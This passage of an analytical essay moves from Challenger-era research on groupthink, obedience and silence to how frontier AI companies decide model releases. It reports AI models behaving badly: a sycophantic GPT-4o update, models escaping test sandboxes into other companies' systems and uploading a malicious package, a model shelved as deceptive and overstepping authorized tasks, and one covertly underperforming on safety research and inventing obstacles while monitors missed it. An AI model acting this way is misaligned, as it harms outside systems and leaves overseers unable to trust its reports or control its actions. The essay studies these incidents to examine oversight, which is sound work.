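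In a more systematic 1989 study, Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer picked out 88 statements in the report that counted for or against groupthink. Those in favour outnumbered those against by two to one, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before the launch.

However, the count depends on whom the commission called. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference. Vaughan (2004) points out in *Theorizing disaster* that the commission called the seven who had opposed launching and none of those who had favoured it. That would tend to make the argument look like a contest between engineers who saw the danger and managers who silenced them.

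Vaughan attributes the Challenger launch to conformity with NASA's procedures and professional habits, not to groupthink. Those habits included a strong preference for numbers over intuition. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes how this conformity silenced people who had information that might have changed the decision. Some deferred to authority. Others thought they had not worked on the boosters recently enough, and left the argument to the engineers presenting it. Unlike groupthink, this conformity doesn't require a close group or a wish for harmony.

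She also found that each site misread the others. People at NASA did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected after the break, and the engineers did not know that people at NASA's two sites had expected the launch to be called off. When the call resumed, everyone appeared to agree, more because the sites were far apart and the line had been muted during the break than because anyone wanted to agree.

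The record supports Vaughan on the teleconference as a whole. Thirty-four people at three sites, arguing openly for hours, hardly seem like a close group protecting its agreement. Groupthink fits the private discussion in Utah much better. That group was isolated, had a pushy leader and followed poor procedure, and these are the parts of Janis's theory that have held up best. But Robert Lund, who gave way there, was under pressure from his boss and his company's main customer, and nothing in the record shows that he cared about agreement for its own sake.

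Vaughan's account also has a weakness. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Roger Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Conformity does not easily explain why he argued as hard as he did.

### Following orders

Obedience means doing what someone with authority says because they have authority. In an experiment at Yale that Stanley Milgram published in 1963, a scientist told volunteers to give another man increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. Of 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although many of them trembled, sweated and protested.

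Some volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiment may have deferred to the Yale scientist because they thought he would know whether the shocks were safe. But when he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers continued to the strongest shock. His knowledge hadn't changed, so trust in it can't explain most of the obedience.

In a hospital, what looks like obedience can be deference to a doctor's knowledge. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. An observer had to stop 21 of them from giving it. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar study with Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues first. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the dose. Because the second study changed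 both the drug and the chance to consult, we can't tell which mattered more. But most nurses who could judge the dose for themselves refused to give it, which suggests that many in the first study had assumed the doctor knew something they didn't.

The difference matters for safety rules. Giving a nurse the right to refuse an order helps if she thinks the dose is wrong, but if she assumes the doctor must be right, she also needs to know something about the drug.

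### Afraid to speak, or sure that it is pointless

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. She came to the idea through a study of eight hospital units, published in 1996. The better-led units had more medication errors on record, the opposite of what she expected. The rates ranged from about 2 errors per 1,000 patient-days in one unit to about 24 in another. Edmondson concluded that people in the better-led units were more willing to talk about errors, so more errors came to light.

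In 1999 Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer speaking up were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss mistakes, and they tended to perform better. These were correlations, and success may also make people feel safe. Her hospital study gives managers a more useful warning, because a department that never reports a concern may be the one where people are most afraid to raise one.

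In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about keeping quiet at work. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. About a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The percentages are rough with only 40 interviews, but the answers show that "fear" of speaking up covers several motives, and that a promise not to fire anyone addresses only the fear of punishment.

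Engineers can also hold back because they think a worry doesn't count until they can prove it. According to a Macmillan communication textbook, some at NASA later testified that they had been reluctant to raise concerns without a full set of data. These engineers may not have feared any penalty.

Low rank makes silence more likely. In a 2006 study, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. Rank mattered less in units where the leading doctors invited and appreciated other people's comments. In a review of a risky launch, the junior people are often the ones who have handled the hardware, so their silence hides the kind of fact the operations lead had.

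### Telling the four apart

To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the person privately believes, why they did not object, and whether they would object if asked alone. The answers below are typical, but a person can have more than one motive.

| | Private belief | Reason for not objecting | Would they object if asked alone? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | The specialist is probably right | The specialist knows better | Usually not, but they may describe a doubt they had before hearing the specialist | Ask for their own assessment and the facts behind it |
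| Groupthink | The group is right, or any doubt is too small to mention | Everyone seems to agree, and an objection would spoil it | Sometimes, if they have doubts they suppressed | Have the leader hold back his view, bring in outsiders and compare options methodically |
| Obedience | The decision may well be wrong | Someone entitled to decide has decided | Often, if the person asking is not the one who gave the order | Give them a right to refuse and someone else to appeal to |
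| Fear or futility | The decision is wrong, or a serious concern remains | Speaking would cost them something or change nothing | Yes, if they trust the person asking | Protect people who object, and show them what their objections changed |

Asking people for their views in private is least useful for telling deference from groupthink, because in both cases they may sincerely agree. Asking what would change their minds can help. Someone who is deferring to the structures engineer would change her answer if the engineer changed his, even if the rest of the group did not, while someone influenced by groupthink would be more likely to keep agreeing with the group.

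The remedies can also work against each other. Turner and Pratkanis (1994), in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, treat groupthink as a group's effort to protect its good opinion of itself. They recommend reducing the need for that protection as well as encouraging intellectual conflict. In an earlier experiment by Turner and three colleagues, groups under threat made better decisions when they had a ready excuse for doing badly. A devil's advocate, assigned to attack the favoured plan, can provide intellectual conflict, but may make a frightened engineer even less willing to join in and cannot reveal a fact that only she knows.

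### "Not of that grade structure"

About six weeks after Challenger broke up, an engineer told government investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch. But, he added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Vaughan quotes him as an example of how engineers accept hierarchy. If he had simply gone along with the decision to launch, his remark would fit groupthink, obedience, fear of speaking up and deference.

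It sounds most like obedience, since he seems to say that stopping a launch was up to people of higher rank. But people often treat rank as a sign of knowledge, so he may have assumed that those above him understood the seals better than he did. He may have feared what would happen to someone of his grade who tried to stop one. Or he may have shared the general view that the boosters were an acceptable risk, and taken his doubts fully seriously only after seven people had died.

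To explain why a Thiokol engineer didn't object to launching Challenger, we first need to know what he believed the night before, when the launch was discussed by teleconference. Notes he made before the launch, or a colleague's memory of what he said in the car park, would be much better evidence than an interview he gave in March, after the disaster. Vaughan found that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the seals but no catastrophe. If he expected the same, he may have had little to object to, and neither obedience nor fear would be needed to explain his silence.

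If he did think the launch was dangerous, his record in other meetings would help explain why he didn't object. An engineer who regularly challenged his equals but never his superiors was probably responding to rank. If he had once challenged a superior and stopped after it went badly, fear or a sense of futility would be more likely. It would also help to know whether he talked to anyone privately afterwards, because a frightened person might confide in a friend, while an obedient one might see no reason to.

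To test for deference, investigators would need to ask whose judgement he had accepted. If he was deferring to Boisjoly and Thompson, the engineers who knew the seals best, he should have wanted to stop the launch. If he was deferring to the managers at Thiokol or Marshall, investigators would need to ask whether he thought they knew more about cold rubber or only that they outranked him. He might have found that hard to answer even that night.

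## Who relies on whom when an AI company releases a model

The Presidential Commission needed months of testimony to work out who had believed what on the night before Challenger's launch. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar decision several times a year, when they must judge whether a new model is safe enough to release to the public. They publish some of their rules for making this decision.

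### How the work divides

Training teams decide what a model learns from and which behaviour to reward. Capability testers measure what it can do, including harmful things such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Security engineers protect the model from theft and isolate it from outside systems during testing. Alignment researchers study whether the model does what people intend. Policy staff know the law and how customers might misuse the model, and executives decide whether to release it.

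Each group's answer depends on the others'. A model that can break into well-protected computers is less worrying if it never tries to do so without permission and has no internet connection. A capability tester may therefore report an alarming skill as manageable, trusting the security engineers to contain it, while those engineers are still working from the skills of last year's model. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a hybrid judgement, as it was for the shuttle.

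### Who advises, who decides and who can object

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff review the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

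The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They receive the staff's comments along with the report, which helps protect against the structural secrecy that kept the engineers' doubts from Columbia's managers. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

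Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than earlier ones. So the people who judge a model's capabilities also influence how much scrutiny it gets.

Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But an engineer who thinks the experts followed every step and still underestimated the risk has no breach to report. She has to submit her objection with the other comments on the draft.

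OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separates advice from decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

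OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, requires the company to record why it accepts a risk, along with any foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. With a similar record, someone at Boeing might have noticed that removing MCAS from the manual undermined the four-second assumption.

It is less clear who does the work behind these recommendations. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

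Google DeepMind discloses much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the company's framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without specifying them.

| | Who advises | Who decides | Who can object or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Its own experts, other staff and usually some outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, whose approval is necessary in some cases; staff can comment on drafts and report breaches |
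| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | The Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | The board, which can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Outside experts, at the company's discretion | Unspecified governance bodies | Not specified |

### Twelve companies compared

Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, compared the published frameworks of twelve AI developers in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

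Several of the criteria concern whether anyone inside the company can challenge a decision. Anthropic's scores below are for an earlier version of its policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
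| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Risk governance as a whole | 49% | 35% | 12% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on internal challenge. Eight scored 10% or less on risk culture, which includes safety drills and whether awareness of risk is part of daily work. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, with 75%. No company had a central office to coordinate all its work on risk.

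Anthropic did much more than OpenAI to protect people who report problems, while OpenAI had a standing group to review the evidence and advise. Protection helps people who are afraid to speak, but a tester who has deferred to a colleague is more likely to mention her earlier doubt if it is someone's job to ask. Even so, OpenAI's group scored only 50% on challenge, partly because the company's leaders can decide without it.

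These scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some of the stronger promises came from companies further from the frontier, which may face less pressure to act on them. Still, most companies could improve their rules by copying their competitors. A company that adopted the best rule from each competitor would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%.

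### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), which is unusually frank about how the company weighed different people's judgements.

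The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, and users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The release checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not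 yet part of the release process.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a popular update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The good results should have counted for much less than they did, because the tests that produced them could not detect this fault. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. If the testers report unease about an update, the chance that it is faulty rises from 5% to about 17%. If users like faulty and sound updates equally often, their approval leaves the chance at 17%. If they like 95% of the faulty updates, which flatter them, and 80% of the sound ones, their approval raises it to 20%.

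On these invented figures, the update was still probably sound. But a delay would have been better if releasing a faulty update is more than about five times as bad as delaying a sound one. Delaying would also have given OpenAI time to ask the testers what had felt wrong.

Gogoll's barriers fit the case well. The researchers who understood emotional reliance were not part of the release process, the testers noticed something without recognizing what it was, and their impression carried less weight than the numbers. Boisjoly had the same difficulty with his concern about the seals. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users liked the model.

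### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

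Reducing the safeguards made sense only if the isolation worked, so the people running the test were presumably relying on it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's governance framework had described it as standard practice to run models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with outgoing connections restricted by default. This description appears in the section on insider threats, next to the screening of employees and contractors. The framework also provides for audits and simulated attacks on OpenAI's security, but it does not assign anyone to confirm that a particular test is sealed off before it starts.

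Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models had thus adopted a false assumption from the people who set up the tests.

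Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Public reports do not make clear who at any of the four companies was supposed to check the isolation beforehand, whether they did, or whether anyone had doubts. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether colleagues deferred to a security specialist who was wrong or each group thought that another had checked.

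It happened at four companies, which suggests that they shared an assumption. A tester who wondered whether sandboxes were good enough could have pointed out that every major competitor relied on them too, but this was weak evidence if none of the companies had tested its sandboxes against models this capable. The sandboxes may have been like the rocket software in the earlier example, which was sound until someone else made the tank lighter.

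Combining two teams' findings can also mislead. Suppose alignment researchers find that a model tries to leave its test environment in one run in 100, and security engineers find that their own attempts to get out succeed one time in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one escape in 10,000 runs, or about a 10% chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs. This assumes that the model is no more likely to try when the environment has a weakness. If it tries only when it has found a weakness it can use, every attempt succeeds, and the company should expect about ten escapes in 1,000 runs. Both measurements would be accurate, but nobody would have checked whether the model's attempts depend on finding a weakness.

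OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes and network access and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools and had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

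The incident came as OpenAI's own tests were showing how capable its models had become. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at this level needs safeguards while still in development, so the capability testers' finding changed what the security engineers had to provide.

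### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

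People had a vague worry about GPT-4o, but no test measured it, and everything they did measure gave good results. By GPT-6.1, the company had a test for the worry and a standard that the model failed to meet. Nobody had to persuade an executive to put an impression ahead of the test results, because the results were themselves a reason for caution.

The case of GPT-6.1 therefore did not test OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to block a launch on qualitative evidence alone. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also more alarming than one that flatters people, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny two months after the Hugging Face incident. Its managers might have released the same model a year earlier. Even so, holding back a finished model is costly, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

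On the day of the Reuters report, the company also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as NASA's reviews normally did. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as a goal to aspire to, because each new level of capability makes a model harder to predict.

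### When the colleague is an AI model

AI companies now give their own models much of the research and testing that specialists used to do, so their staff must decide how far to defer to the models. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that people should weigh a model's answers rather than fully defer to them. They should normally give a reliable system's answer great weight, but reconsider if the question falls outside the area where someone has validated the system, if it makes recurring errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they know something it has probably not considered. The first condition proved important in November 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when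 the work was presented as capabilities research, but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and the company's monitors mostly missed this. The model's record on ordinary programming was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on safety work. If a researcher asks such a model to find a way around a monitoring system and it reports that it cannot, she may conclude that the monitor is strong when the model hardly tried, and everyone who relies on her result will then be misled too. Anthropic recommends that the industry hold evidence to very high standards once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because the systems might have manipulated it.

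### Is this the drift seen at NASA and Boeing?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are repeating the pattern behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes. They identify four mechanisms. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case. Each release without a disaster seems to show that the next will be safe. Divisions between teams keep warnings from the people who decide. Independent oversight weakens until companies are largely checking themselves.

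On this account, a company could have a disaster even if it followed all its safety procedures and nobody was reckless, because the drift happens through the procedures. Thiokol's analysis of the cold flight, for example, shrank to one reassuring page as it went through the proper reviews.

The comparison is strongest on oversight. AI companies write the frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have met their own standards, much as Boeing's employees approved documents on the FAA's behalf. The FAA could at least have withdrawn Boeing's authority to do so. AI companies can also rewrite their rules, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests mainly on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

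The evidence on warnings is weaker. Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on public resignations by safety researchers. These show that some people disagreed with their employers, but not that the warnings failed to reach the people in charge, who may have heard them and disagreed.

A more basic problem is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry examined. That makes the pattern look real but less useful for prediction. If every organization that has a disaster shows these signs, and so do 90% of those that don't, finding them at an AI company multiplies the odds of a disaster by only about 1.1.

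One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to look at what prompts a company to change its rules. Changes in response to new information about safety would suggest learning, while loosening the rules in response to competition would suggest drift. The evidence so far is mixed.

OpenAI's changes in August 2026 look like learning, because they followed a safety incident and evidence of a dangerous capability. xAI's changes look more like drift. Its February 2025 framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August of that year the wording was only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues list this among the changes that companies made without a clear justification.

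Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the company's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, though it admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Under the proposed test, loosening a rule because of competition is a sign of drift.

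But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, and the same revision introduced regular Risk Reports. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Openly deciding to accept more risk may be a mistake, but it differs from the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described, and outsiders can see the decision and argue about it.

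The technology differs too. Shuttle engineers could measure how much rubber had burned away, whereas AI researchers often cannot agree on whether a strange answer is a fault. Each shuttle flight also used much the same design, while a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, so a record of safe releases is even weaker evidence than NASA's 24 flights. But a company can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, and it can withdraw a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, although withdrawal does not help once a model has broken into somebody else's computers.

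In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on many of the same disasters but reach a different conclusion. They reject both the idea that AI is too novel for ordinary safety engineering and the focus on existential risk from future systems. In their view, safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and incentives, so no test of a model alone can establish it. Both OpenAI cases support this view. The changes to GPT-4o looked good when considered separately but did harm in combination, and the Hugging Face incident depended on the sandbox as well as the model. But that incident also makes it harder to dismiss as speculation the danger of models escaping their developers' control.

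AI companies are also much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. That awareness did not prevent the incidents of 2026, but OpenAI paused a major training run after the first one and later shelved a model. People who have come to see a fault as normal do not behave this way. But NASA also reacted firmly at first, with the launch constraint that Mulloy then kept waiving. Whether OpenAI's stricter rules hold up better will depend on how often its leaders grant exceptions when the rules delay a product.

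## What AI company staff can infer from how their colleagues behave

Most employees of a frontier AI company have no say in whether it releases a model. They keep the computers running, build products or sell them. Some still worry about what they are helping to build, and the easiest way for them to find reassurance is to look at the colleagues whose job is to study the danger.

Suppose an engineer maintains the network that links a company's training computers. She has heard that advanced AI could kill everyone, but she cannot judge the claim, so she reasons like this:

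1. The colleagues who study the danger know more about it than I do.
2. If the work were unacceptable, they would object or leave.
3. They have done neither.
4. So I may treat the work as acceptable.

The network engineer is deferring to her colleagues without having asked them anything. She is guessing what they think from the fact that they still come to work, whereas the operations lead at the launch review at least heard what the structures engineer thought.

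The argument has some force. If an airline's mechanics refused to fly on its planes, passengers would be right to worry, so the mechanics' willingness to fly should be some evidence that the planes are safe. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the mechanics would stop flying if something were wrong.

### What the specialists know

An alignment researcher knows more than a network engineer about how often a model deceives the people testing it. But whether the company's work is acceptable also depends on what rival companies and governments would do if the company stopped, and the researcher doesn't learn that by studying models.

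The specialists also disagree with one another. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) summarizes an Axios report based on more than 20 interviews about OpenAI and Anthropic. Some experts were convinced that people could keep control of AI even if its abilities grew sharply. Others thought companies should pause training new models. An engineer cannot defer to both groups, and she cannot tell which view a colleague holds from the fact that he still comes to work.

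An AI company may lack some relevant expertise altogether. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. If he is right, the people who know most about the models may know little about running a hazardous operation.

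### Specialists who object and stay

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

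Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He was not a safety specialist. By the network engineer's reasoning, his departure alone need not have troubled her much, because the safety specialists had stayed. But several of them then publicly agreed with him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men.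 *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

All three worked at Anthropic when they wrote this. They study the danger and have said they think it could be catastrophic, and they stayed. The engineer was therefore wrong to think that the specialists had not objected and to treat their staying as a sign that they considered the risk low.

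Marks's remark conflicts with her assumption that the people who know most are the calmest, but he was giving only his own impression. Senior staff may worry more because they see more, including models that the company has not released. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its longest-serving staff may already have been more worried when they arrived.

Hubinger was also talking mainly about the future. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he judged current models to be low-risk. He could therefore tell an engineer that this month's model was safe but that the industry was not on a safe path.

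### Reasons for staying

Marks said that companies keep building something they fear because of commercial pressure and because they believe competitors would be less responsible. The belief about competitors can justify staying at almost any level of risk. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if her careful company stays in the race, and a 20% chance if it drops out and a careless rival takes the lead. She has a good reason to stay. She would have a similar reason if the figures were 1.5% and 2%, or 45% and 60%. Her colleagues can infer from her staying that she thinks the risk is lower with the company in the race, but not how high she thinks that risk is.

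The comparison also depends on how the rival would behave if her company dropped out. If the rival is hurrying mainly because her company is close behind, the risk without her company might be 12% instead of 20%, and her reason for staying would disappear.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that people at Anthropic are badly placed to check this. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in November. In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes models more capable, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Distrust of its rivals justified much of this, so Anthropic's staff found their own company's pace harder to defend as they thought more charitably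 of OpenAI.

Zarkesh thinks the same pressure works on individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm, and they have trouble noticing a bias that all their clever, well-meaning colleagues share. He writes that he did not appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left. If he is right, "our rivals would be worse" is an inherited assumption, like Boeing's four seconds, and a hundred colleagues who stay because of it provide little more evidence than one.

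Other people stay, or join, because they hope to change what the company does. Joe Carlsmith had led a team at the funder Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how bad it might be. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. When someone takes a job to make a dangerous technology less dangerous, that gives his colleagues no reason to think it is safe. Some who stay are unsure. One Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker that he often wonders if "maybe we should just stop" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026).

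Employees with shares may also stay because of them, or may believe that the work is acceptable partly because they gain financially from believing it. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before their shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He gave up those shares but kept the ones he had earned at OpenAI.

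### What departures show

Staff might take a colleague's resignation as strong evidence that the work is unacceptable, even if they treat staying as only weak evidence that it is acceptable. In 2024, after Jan Leike and other senior safety staff left OpenAI, the Center for AI Policy argued that cynics could not explain why people would give up high salaries over a danger they did not believe in. Lawfare published the view that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

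The sacrifice shows that the leavers were sincere, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, because the people who leave are not a fair sample either. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 40 of them think its work is unacceptable. Over two years, 20 of those 40 leave, and 6 of the other 60 leave for ordinary reasons.

| | Number | Share who think the work is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
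| All the researchers at the start | 100 | 40% |
| Those who left | 26 | 77% |
| Those who stayed | 74 | 27% |

Someone who listened only to former employees would greatly overestimate how many specialists object, and asking only current employees would lead to an underestimate. Concern among current employees would also appear to fall over the two years, even though nobody had changed their mind and the work had become no safer. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which had lost most of its most safety-conscious employees by late 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

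Staff can learn more from a colleague's reasons for leaving than from the departure itself. Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, an approach that guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable, citing the Hugging Face breach. He also wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hardworking and tried to make good choices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But in his account, they were too busy with the next launch to take enough care.

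A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The spokesperson said it was also strengthening the security of its test environments and working more with outside evaluators. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had announced days earlier, supports this account. But the spokesperson did not address Robinson's point about missing expertise. A current employee could investigate that by asking who in the company has run a reactor or certified an aircraft.

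People who know a departing colleague's track record can reasonably give more weight to the departure itself. Matias (2026), who considers Robinson one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knows, wrote that others should take notice when such a man decides he cannot solve a problem from the inside. An OpenAI employee who doesn't know Robinson and has only read the headline has no such record to go on.

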